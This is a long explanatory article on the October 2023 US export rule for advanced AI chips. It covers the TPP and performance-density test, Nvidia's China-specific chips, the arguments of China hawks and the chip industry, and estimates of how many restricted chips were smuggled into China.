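# The October 2023 US chip export rule: performance density and cloud access

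## What the rule changed and how its chip test works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. On 17 October 2023 it released a rule that rewrote the test for which chips are restricted. The rule removed a limit on how fast a chip may exchange data with other chips, which the American chip designer Nvidia had built two products to meet. It added a limit on computing power per square millimetre of silicon and extended the controls to 43 more countries. BIS also asked for comments on whether the government should regulate the renting of computing power to train large AI models. BIS published the rule on 25 October, and it took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS released two companion rules at the same time. One covered the machines that make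 chips, and the other added the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads to the list of firms that American suppliers may not serve without a licence.

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular sale abroad. BIS keeps a control list with a technical description of each kind of sensitive good, and a seller whose product fits a description has to apply to BIS before shipping it to certain destinations. Advanced AI chips are listed under entry 3A090. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses a licence unless the applicant can make a case for an exception, and under a presumption of approval, it grants one unless it finds a reason not to. The rules of 2022 and 2023 both set a presumption of denial for the strongest chips bound for China. A chip that fitted the description was therefore very hard to sell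 there, but a chip just outside it needed no licence under that entry, so designers had a strong incentive to make chips that fell just outside the description.

### The 2022 test and two chips that passed it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 3A090 in October 2022, mainly for military reasons. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and AI surveillance to track its citizens.

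The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The first was computing power of at least 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or an equivalent amount on numbers of another length. This limit is usually given as 4,800, the product of 600 and 8. The second condition concerned the interconnect, the links over which a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, added up in both directions over all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory, the chip's working memory.

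The interconnect matters because no single chip can train a large AI model. Many chips each do part of the calculation and then exchange results, so slow links between them slow the whole group, however fast each chip is. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives this as the background to the data-rate limit.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip could avoid it by falling short on either one, and Nvidia chose to reduce the interconnect speed. Its A100, then a standard chip for AI data centres, exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Before the end of 2022, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which ran at 400. Lenovo Press, in a product guide for servers that use the A800, describes this as the only difference between the two chips. The Express Tribune carried a Reuters report in which an Nvidia spokesperson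 said the A800 "meets the US Government's clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, which addressed the entry's wording about programmable chips. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100, the A100's much faster successor. AleksandarK, in *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market*, reported that the Chinese version, the H800, had restrictions similar to the A800's.

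All of this was legal, and BIS did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the 2022 rule. It concluded that the rule had set its threshold in the wrong place. In the preamble to the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some chips not covered by the 2022 entry "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered.

### How the new test measures a chip

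The new version of 3A090 has no interconnect condition. In reply to a commenter who wanted a clearer definition of the transfer rate (topic 21 in the preamble), BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". But the revised entry, which is the text that binds exporters, contains no such parameter, and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, also says BIS removed it. The reply looks like a drafting error. Entry 3A991, which covers weaker chips, still has a transfer-rate limit of 150 gigabytes per second, but it triggers only the lighter anti-terrorism controls.

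Removing the link-speed criterion brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. The A800 had the same computing power as the A100, which was above the 4,800 threshold, and the H800 exceeded it by more. BIS added the density measure to address a different workaround, shown in the worked example below.

The entry now rests on two quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) takes over from the 2022 measure of computing power, with a tighter definition, because many commenters had complained that nobody could tell what counted as an "operation". The technical notes to 3A090 define it as

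TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps: multiply two numbers and add a third, D = A × B + C. Neural networks consist largely of such steps. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention that counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so that "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on a datasheet. The bit length is that of the larger of the two numbers that the chip multiplies, and it puts chips that work in different formats on one scale: 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

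Further provisions stop a seller from choosing a favourable figure. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The peak rate is the highest the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. Datasheets often quote a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but under the notes only the lower, dense figure counts, which favours the seller.

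Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a finished chip may hold several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. CSET explains that in practice this means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or below. At a briefing in November 2023, Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, said that the whole of such a die counts, including its memory caches, but that separate stacks of memory in the same package do not. A designer who wants to lower the density by adding area therefore has to add modern silicon, which is expensive, because cheap older silicon or extra memory placed beside the processor doesn't count.

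Entry 3A090 combines the two quantities in four thresholds. Paragraph a holds the stronger chips and paragraph b the weaker ones.

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |
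| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |

CSET offers a plausible explanation for why the rule regulates performance density. Officials wanted to lower the limit on computing power from 4,800 to 1,600 to cover smaller data-centre chips that a buyer could use in greater numbers. A limit of 1,600 alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates the two groups because it is a proxy for how modern a chip is. Newer designs and finer manufacturing fit more operations into the same area, usually with less energy and at a lower cost per trained model.

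### What happens when a designer splits a chip

The A100 makes a good test case. Nvidia lists it at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. Whole, the chip meets both conditions of paragraph a. (The limits of 4,800 and 5.92 both lie just under the A100's own values, which suggests that BIS used this chip as its yardstick.)

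Now suppose that a designer sells the same silicon as two half-size chips with a TPP of 2,496 each. The October 2022 test would not have controlled either half, however fast its links, and a buyer could have matched an A100 by ordering two. BIS wrote that density prevents this workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Halving a chip halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays at 6.04, and a.2 covers any data-centre chip that dense with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

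Dividing the chip into thirds doesn't avoid the licence requirement either. Each third has a TPP of 1,664 on about 275 square millimetres, so its density is still 6.04. The designer could spread the same circuits over a larger die. At just over 281 square millimetres, the density drops below 5.92 and the chip moves from paragraph a to paragraph b. To leave the entry altogether, its density must fall below 3.2, which takes more than 520 square millimetres (1,664 ÷ 3.2). Three such chips would use over 1,560 square millimetres of modern silicon to do the work that the undivided chip does with 826.

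Quarters do escape the rule, because each has a TPP of 1,248, below the floor of 1,600 under which density doesn't matter. But BIS applies the test at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board, as it had already done in 2022, so four quarters on one board count as a single item with a TPP of 4,992. To stay below the floor, they have to sit on separate boards, where exchanging data is slower and takes more equipment. The density test makes splitting much less attractive, but still leaves it open to anyone prepared to work with many small chips.

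The entry is stricter for more powerful chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more stays outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below 4,800 and its performance density is below 1.6. Even at a TPP of 2,400, this takes more than 1,500 square millimetres. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, so nobody can make such a chip as a single die. A package of several large dies could in principle stay outside the entry, but it would need a lot of silicon.

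A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needed a density under 3.2, which requires a die of at least 750 square millimetres, and a die that large can be made. So the most powerful single-die data-centre chip that the 2023 test left unrestricted had slightly less than half the TPP of an A100. Nvidia later designed its H20 for China to fit these limits. The test did not limit how fast such a chip could exchange data with other chips, because BIS had removed that condition.

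### Gaming chips and the 25-day notification

The chips in high-end gaming computers come from the same modern factories as AI chips and do much the same arithmetic, so a test of TPP and density alone would cover many of them. BIS wanted to avoid this, so Note 2 to the entry exempts any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". According to CSET, which classified more than 100 chips under the new test, BIS and company lawyers will look at whether a chip has features that only a data centre needs, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and at how press releases and datasheets describe it. The second condition depends on a company's purpose in making and selling a chip, which is more subjective than any other criterion in 3A090, and BIS asked for comments on how to define it better.

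BIS created a middle category between chips that need a full licence and chips that need nothing. A licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers gaming and other non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as the data-centre chips in paragraph b. BIS said "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use the weaker data-centre chips to train large AI systems, and it wanted to see where they were going before deciding whether to object.

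To use the exception, the seller needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under that order to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS and the other export-control agencies have 25 calendar days to review the notification. On the twenty-fifth day, the online system shows either a confirmation number, which the seller enters in the export declaration, or a notice that the seller may not use the exception. Sales to military users or for military uses do not qualify. CSET calls this an expedited licence because BIS can refuse, and adds that the standard BIS would use to decide was unknown.

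Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, is a graphics card for gamers with a TPP of about 5,300, which is too high for the exemption in Note 2. A data-centre chip with that score would face a presumption of denial for China, but the RTX 4090 needs only the 25-day notification because it is a gaming product. CSET notes that a seller could ship it to a subsidiary of the Chinese firm Baidu in Vietnam without any notice. BIS estimated that there would be 3,000 notifications a year and 200 additional licence applications.

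### Which countries and which companies

The 2022 controls applied to chips going to China and Macau. BIS feared that buyers would route chips through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI, so the October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to three country groups. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and the rule treats Macau the same way. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Cyprus and Israel appear in these groups but are exempt because they also belong to a group of friendly countries. By CSET's count, the change added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Among these 43, Chinese researchers co-write AI papers most often with colleagues in Pakistan,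 Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

This country list has since changed. In January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of that scheme, restored the licence requirements for the three groups, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The November rule still measures computing power in TPP.

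The controls also cover chips that never enter the United States if their production relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS calls this a foreign direct product rule, and the 2023 rule applied it to the wider list of countries. This puts a burden on foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan, which make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese firm may send a foundry a design that exceeds the limits, and CSET points out that foundries could not read TPP or density from a design file and relied largely on what the customer told them. BIS therefore gave them a cruder warning sign. If a Chinese customer's product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry has to investigate further before it makes the chip. The A100, with 54 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, would trigger the warning.

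When a chip in paragraph a needs a full licence, BIS applies a presumption of denial to sales to Macau and the countries in group D:5, which include China. It applies the same presumption in the other countries on the list if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. For all other buyers in those countries, it presumes approval. CSET gives the example of Nvidia's H100 in Saudi Arabia, where BIS would probably approve a sale to a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud and refuse one to a subsidiary of Alibaba.

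Under the headquarters test, a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence to send a chip covered by 3A090 even to Germany or Japan if it knows that the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS said it had seen reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it wanted to stop them from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train their models there. CSET describes this as the first time that BIS had used a customer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. The review is less strict than for shipments to China itself. CSET expected BIS to judge an H100 sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case, and chips that qualify for the NAC exception could still go to such subsidiaries freely.

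As BIS wrote it in 2023, the headquarters requirement applied to the movement of chips. A supplier needed a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese company for use in Frankfurt. The rule did not require a licence if the company instead rented time on H100s owned by an American or European cloud provider, in Frankfurt or in Virginia, because no chip went to a Chinese company.

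## The case for tighter controls and the case of Nvidia and the industry

The October 2023 rule did not fully satisfy either group that had lobbied over it. China hawks, the lawmakers and analysts who want tighter limits on China's access to US technology, welcomed the new chip test, but the lawmakers among them thought BIS was too slow and too lenient. Nvidia and the chip industry's trade associations worried that the limits were too broad and that the United States was imposing them alone. The industry accepted that the government has to protect national security, and some analysts who supported the rule accepted that American chip firms would find it harder to compete. But the two sides disagreed about where the limit should be and what China would do without American chips.

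### The security argument

The case for controlling chips starts with the computing power that large AI models need. In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed military uses for the most advanced models, including automatic target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyber attacks. Experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the bureau in *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) that a developer needed thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips to train such a model at a reasonable cost. They thought enforcement was "relatively tractable" at that scale.

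The same experts said the argument is weaker for specialised models, such as those that classify images or steer robots. These needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips, and a developer could also train them fairly cheaply on gaming cards outside the controls. Some of the military uses that worried BIS, such as target recognition, look closer to these small models than to large general-purpose ones. Denying China chips is therefore more likely to hold back its largest models than to keep AI out of its weapons.

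The argument for tighter controls also rests on the difficulty of identifying military buyers. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to make civilian technology available to the armed forces. BIS wrote that this made it "much more challenging" for officials and exporters to identify sales that would serve only civil purposes. Refusing to sell to known military buyers would not be enough. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, cites reports that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained restricted chips through smugglers. If nobody can reliably tell which customers are safe, the remaining option is to refuse the strongest chips to all of them, even if most don't work for the army. Many purely commercial customers therefore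 lose access.

The hawks' last point was that a published numerical limit lets designers aim just below it, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and H800. In July 2023 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. Their *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Strengthening Export Controls* (2023) complained that Chinese firms still had legal access to chips that could "efficiently train artificial intelligence models". They asked BIS to lower the link-speed limit of 600 gigabytes per second far enough to prevent "clever engineering". BIS went further and dropped the link-speed condition altogether.

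By October the hawks were attacking BIS itself. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had just released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, despite American restrictions on both firms. Gallagher and Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the White House on 6 October. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), they argued that the controls themselves were sound and that the bureaucracy "is failing export controls". They accused BIS of listening more to the companies it regulates than to Congress, and wrote that advances in large language models since 2022 had made the danger greater, especially from Chinese cyber operations. They wanted four things:

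- updated chip and equipment rules that would cut off workarounds
- full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei
- a licence requirement for cloud computing
- enforcement of BIS's own 60-day deadline for blacklisting firms that do not complete an inspection. BIS had just cleared 27 firms that had gone an average of 728 days without one.

Gallagher was harsher the next day, saying BIS had "repeatedly refused to enforce this rule and honor its spirit" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Chairman Gallagher Calls for Export Controls*, 2023). Some of the evidence for this charge was weak. Rubio and Hawley (2023), two Republican senators, had complained to Raimondo in June that BIS approved 88 percent of licence applications for China in 2021 and 94 percent in 2020. Those figures cover all kinds of goods, leave out sales for which companies never applied because they expected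 a refusal, and predate the controls on AI chips.

The October 2023 rule met the demand for tighter chip limits but not the demands about cloud computing and blocking sanctions. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023), McCaul said that the new rules "move the ball forward" but that preventing workarounds would take "continued vigilance".

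Supporters of tighter controls are making much the same complaint in 2026, but about different loopholes. In July, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren demanded documents from BIS about gaps she said the agency had opened by trying to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Standard reported that senators from both parties have also pressed BIS about Chinese firms' subsidiaries that order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC.

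### Raimondo's warning to chip designers

Raimondo shared the hawks' worry about chips designed to fall just under the limit. Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, Nvidia had designed three new chips for China. Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reported Raimondo's response at a defence conference on 2 December. Raimondo told the chip executives in the audience who had lost revenue, "Such is life." If a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" and the result let China do AI, Raimondo said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

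Businesses like a numerical test because they can measure a chip, find that it falls below the threshold, and invest in making it. Raimondo was now warning that a chip could pass the published test and still face a ban if it was useful enough for AI. The threat was credible because the government had just shown how fast it could act. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), officials told Nvidia on 23 October that the controls already applied to its strongest data-centre chips, more than three weeks before the rule took effect for everyone else.

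Nvidia replied that it was working on compliant products by "following the government's clear guidelines", according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'* (2023). The company was relying on the published numbers, although Raimondo was asking it to respect their purpose.

Raimondo also asked Congress for more money for BIS, comparing its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets. Gallagher, McCaul and Elise Stefanik, another senior House Republican, refused to discuss an increase until BIS changed its approach. They said in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls* (2023) that cutting off SMIC or revoking Huawei's licences was "not a matter of money, but political will". That is a fair point about revoking licences, but it's less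 convincing for inspecting sites abroad and tracing smuggled chips, which take staff.

### The industry's argument

The industry's case begins with research budgets. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, argued that sales pay for research, which produces better chips, which win more sales. American chip firms make over 80 percent of their sales abroad, and China alone accounted for 35 percent in 2022. The association argued that losing a large part of that market would leave American firms with less to spend on staying ahead. It could quote the Commerce Department, which had acknowledged in December 2023 that export controls "may reduce" the funds available for corporate research. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes,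 Will Be Continually Updated*, Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, said that China was the most profitable part of the market.

The 35 percent figure overstates what was at stake, because it covers all chips, including ordinary ones in cars and appliances, while the rule restricted only a small group of the most advanced ones. The loss fell mainly on a few companies, especially Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had complained of being "unable to sell more advanced semiconductor chips" to one of its largest markets.

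Nvidia was calmer when it addressed its investors. In a filing with the US stock-market regulator on the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia (2023) listed seven affected products, from the A100 to the RTX 4090 gaming card. It warned that the licence requirement might delay new products, interrupt support for existing customers and force it to move some operations out of the affected countries. It also had no assurance that BIS would grant any licences. But it expected no meaningful effect on its results in the near term because demand elsewhere was so strong. Fortune (2023) reported in November that Nvidia still held this view, though it now expected its sales in China to fall significantly. A lost Chinese sale cost Nvidia little while other customers were waiting for every chip it could supply. The revenue argument was therefore mainly about later years, when supply might catch up with demand.

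BIS had already answered a version of this argument. In the preamble to the October 2023 rule, it replied to 78 topics raised in public comments on the October 2022 rule. Because the comments were on the earlier rule, the replies don't address objections to the density test or the longer list of countries. On lost revenue (topic 9), a commenter had written that American companies often reinvest their earnings from China in research. BIS agreed that trade with China was important and said it had kept the controls narrow for that reason. It wrote that it took such concerns into account, but that they "cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security. BIS did not dispute that the controls would reduce research funding, and it did not estimate by how much.

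The industry's second objection was that limits imposed by one country shift sales to foreign competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in its first reaction, *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023), that "overly broad, unilateral controls" encourage foreign customers "to look elsewhere". In later comments, it explained that even when allied governments restrict similar goods, they don't copy the American limits on particular users and uses, so a foreign competitor may be free to make a sale that an American firm must refuse. The association also described "design-out", in which some customers the rules don't cover avoid American parts because they fear that a future rule will interrupt their supplies.

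The association predicted more specifically that broader controls would encourage Chinese suppliers to invest. If the United States restricts only the very best chips, a Chinese competitor has a small protected market and little commercial reason to spend what it takes to catch up. Restricting weaker chips too enlarges that market and makes the investment more profitable. The competitor's chips only need to be "good enough", not as good as Nvidia's. As a sign that this was happening, the association noted that Chinese manufacturers had won 47 percent of Chinese foundries' tenders for chipmaking machines from January to August 2023. That figure covers machines, not AI chips, and doesn't separate the effect of American controls from that of China's own policy. Emily Benson, in CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), noted that China's drive for self-sufficiency long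 predates the Biden administration. The association also cited products like Huawei's new chip to show that China was advancing despite the controls, while the hawks cited the chip to show that BIS was not enforcing them.

A commenter wrote that the 2022 rule had significantly boosted China's makers of chip materials (topic 18). BIS conceded that Chinese firms might try to fill the gap, but replied that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself, and that it would adjust them if this changed. That reply is reasonable for the strongest AI chips, but less so for the weaker ones that BIS added in 2023, since a Chinese designer can match those sooner. However, the blacklisting of Biren and Moore Threads made it much harder for those two designers to have their chips made abroad. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, said American chip designers could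 take some solace in seeing their biggest Chinese competitors "getting pummeled" as well.

Another commenter questioned whether the controls would affect the Chinese military at all (topic 15). The commenter wrote that the military's systems mostly run on older chips made in China, and that China could probably develop better ones if it needed them, though slowly and at significant cost. BIS accepted that some Chinese weapons do not need the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers engineers use to design weapons. The point about supercomputers is stronger, because a weapon that runs on old chips may have been designed using new ones. BIS offered no evidence in the reply for either claim. The commenter also partly conceded the case for controls, since delay and expense for China are much of what their supporters hope to achieve.

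The industry's remaining objection was that broad limits catch harmless products. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt any chip that shops sell from stock to the general public and that buyers can install themselves. It borrowed the wording from an existing exemption for mass-market software, arguing that nobody can effectively control goods sold this way. The exemption would help gaming cards like the RTX 4090, but a card that is harmless in a gamer's computer can also be useful in a rack of several hundred. CNAS's experts thought the problem of separating data-centre chips from consumer ones was "to some extent intractable".

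The association also objected to the density test. It saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" to require a full licence for a data-centre chip with a TPP just below 4,800 merely because it is dense, when BIS tolerates gaming chips of the same power. It asked BIS to allow the 25-day notification instead. The objection is reasonable for a single chip, but it doesn't address the bulk buyers BIS had in mind when it added the density test.

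The association called the notification procedure "effectively a new license requirement" and asked for a way to appeal refusals. It was also wary of exempting chips with built-in technical safeguards, an idea on which BIS had requested comments. It warned that foreign customers would suspect the US government of using such features to watch them.

By 2026, supporters of selling chips to China had also begun to argue that American chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Janet Egan, an analyst at CNAS, calls this an "illusion".

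### BIS in the middle, and Beijing's response

BIS presented the rule as a compromise. "We don't want to be more restrictive than necessary," Raimondo told reporters before its release, according to Export Compliance Daily. The aim was to "significantly slow" China's development of the most advanced AI without restricting most chips for phones, laptops, cars and games. Raimondo promised to update the rules at least once a year. To the hawks, this meant BIS could close loopholes after companies found them, while the industry saw that any product it designed for China could soon be restricted.

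Outside analysts saw the same tension. Elizabeth Rosenberg of CNAS thought the controls were justified but made it harder for American firms to compete. She also thought BIS had gained a "more sophisticated understanding" of how companies legally avoid controls. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, told the journalist Will Henshall that companies would keep changing their behaviour and "find ways to continue to make money". Scharre thought the administration had settled on a flexible approach for this reason (Henshall, 2023, *What to Know About the U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports*).

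The state-owned China Daily (2023) reported that Chinese officials expressed strong dissatisfaction with the rule. Like the American industry, they argued that it would disrupt the global supply chain and harm multinational companies. The newspaper also quoted the Semiconductor Industry Association's statement against the rule. CSIS's Benson thought China was unlikely to retaliate in kind, partly because American officials had briefed Beijing in advance and partly because China's weak economy needed foreign investment. After the 2022 controls, China had barred the American memory maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure and required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

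Supporters of tighter controls and the chip industry still disagree about whether a numerical threshold can remain effective when companies can design chips that fall just below it, whether denying chips to China slows its AI development more than it strengthens Chinese chipmakers, and whether renting a chip through the cloud should be regulated like buying one.

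## Do the chip limits work, and at what cost?

Nvidia responded to the October 2023 rule with the H20, a data-centre chip for the Chinese market. It performs 296 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre die but disabled most of its computing capacity, so the H20's performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. According to CSET, a data-centre chip with a TPP below 2,400 falls under 3A090 only if its density is 3.2 or more. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a licence or notification.

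Nvidia's other designs for China followed the same pattern. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, and the smaller L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just below the floor of 1,600. It also cut the TPP of its RTX 4090 gaming card to about 4,700. Raimondo threatened to control such redesigns at once, but the government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

### What the test leaves out

The 2023 test does not include link speed or memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its working memory. The H20 matches or beats the H100 on both.

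| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |

Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering a user. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory for each one. The H20 does this in 17.5 milliseconds, or about 57 tokens a second, compared with about 48 for the H100. The arithmetic takes the H20 only about half a millisecond per token, so its low TPP hardly matters.

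The H20's advantage shrinks when a provider serves many users together, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them and has more arithmetic to do per reading. In training, an extreme case of this, the chip processes thousands of tokens at once, and the H20 runs at roughly 15 percent of the H100's speed. Fast links between chips help with both serving and training, but the H20's slow arithmetic leaves its links partly idle in training. The links get more use when a provider serves a model too large for one chip, because the chips exchange results for every token.

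The 2023 test was therefore much better at restricting the training of models than their use. This matched BIS's stated concern at the time, the training of large models. But developers now also train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding good answers. This requires generating a lot of text, so a chip that is good at running models also helps with training.

Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted the chip, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, the two properties missing from the 2023 test. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. The government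 reversed its decision in July, but sales did not recover because China then restricted H20 imports itself.

This episode supports both the hawks' complaint that chip designers will aim just below any published limit and the industry's complaint that a company can follow the limits and still lose billions when officials change their minds.

### How many restricted chips reached China anyway

The limits can only work if restricted chips stay out of China, and many have not. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all AI computing power in China, and three times what China got from H20 imports before April 2025.

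Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of known dealers by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

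The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Two cases also account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions. In one, involving the cloud company Megaspeed, Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of the missing chips. Earlier estimates from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with Epoch AI's, but they support it less than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

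*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from the firm's commercial database, which tracks where chips are made and where they go.

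The firm published some supporting evidence on 4 December. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, compared trade statistics and found that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of that gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell.

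The stronger evidence is the price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia, which averages $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. On this basis, Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. Licensed sales probably don't explain it, because the January 2026 rule discussed below eases the limits only for chips shipped from the United States. But $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, and at 14 kilowatts apiece these would draw around 0.4 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts therefore depends on earlier shipments or on data that outsiders can't check.

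A narrower comparison in Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* also points to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The exact amount smuggled is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be small.

The reported methods are fairly simple. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, which summarises a report by The Information, data centres in Southeast Asia received the chips legally and had them installed and tested. Dealers then took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips were reaching Chinese universities. Financing filings suggest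 that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*.

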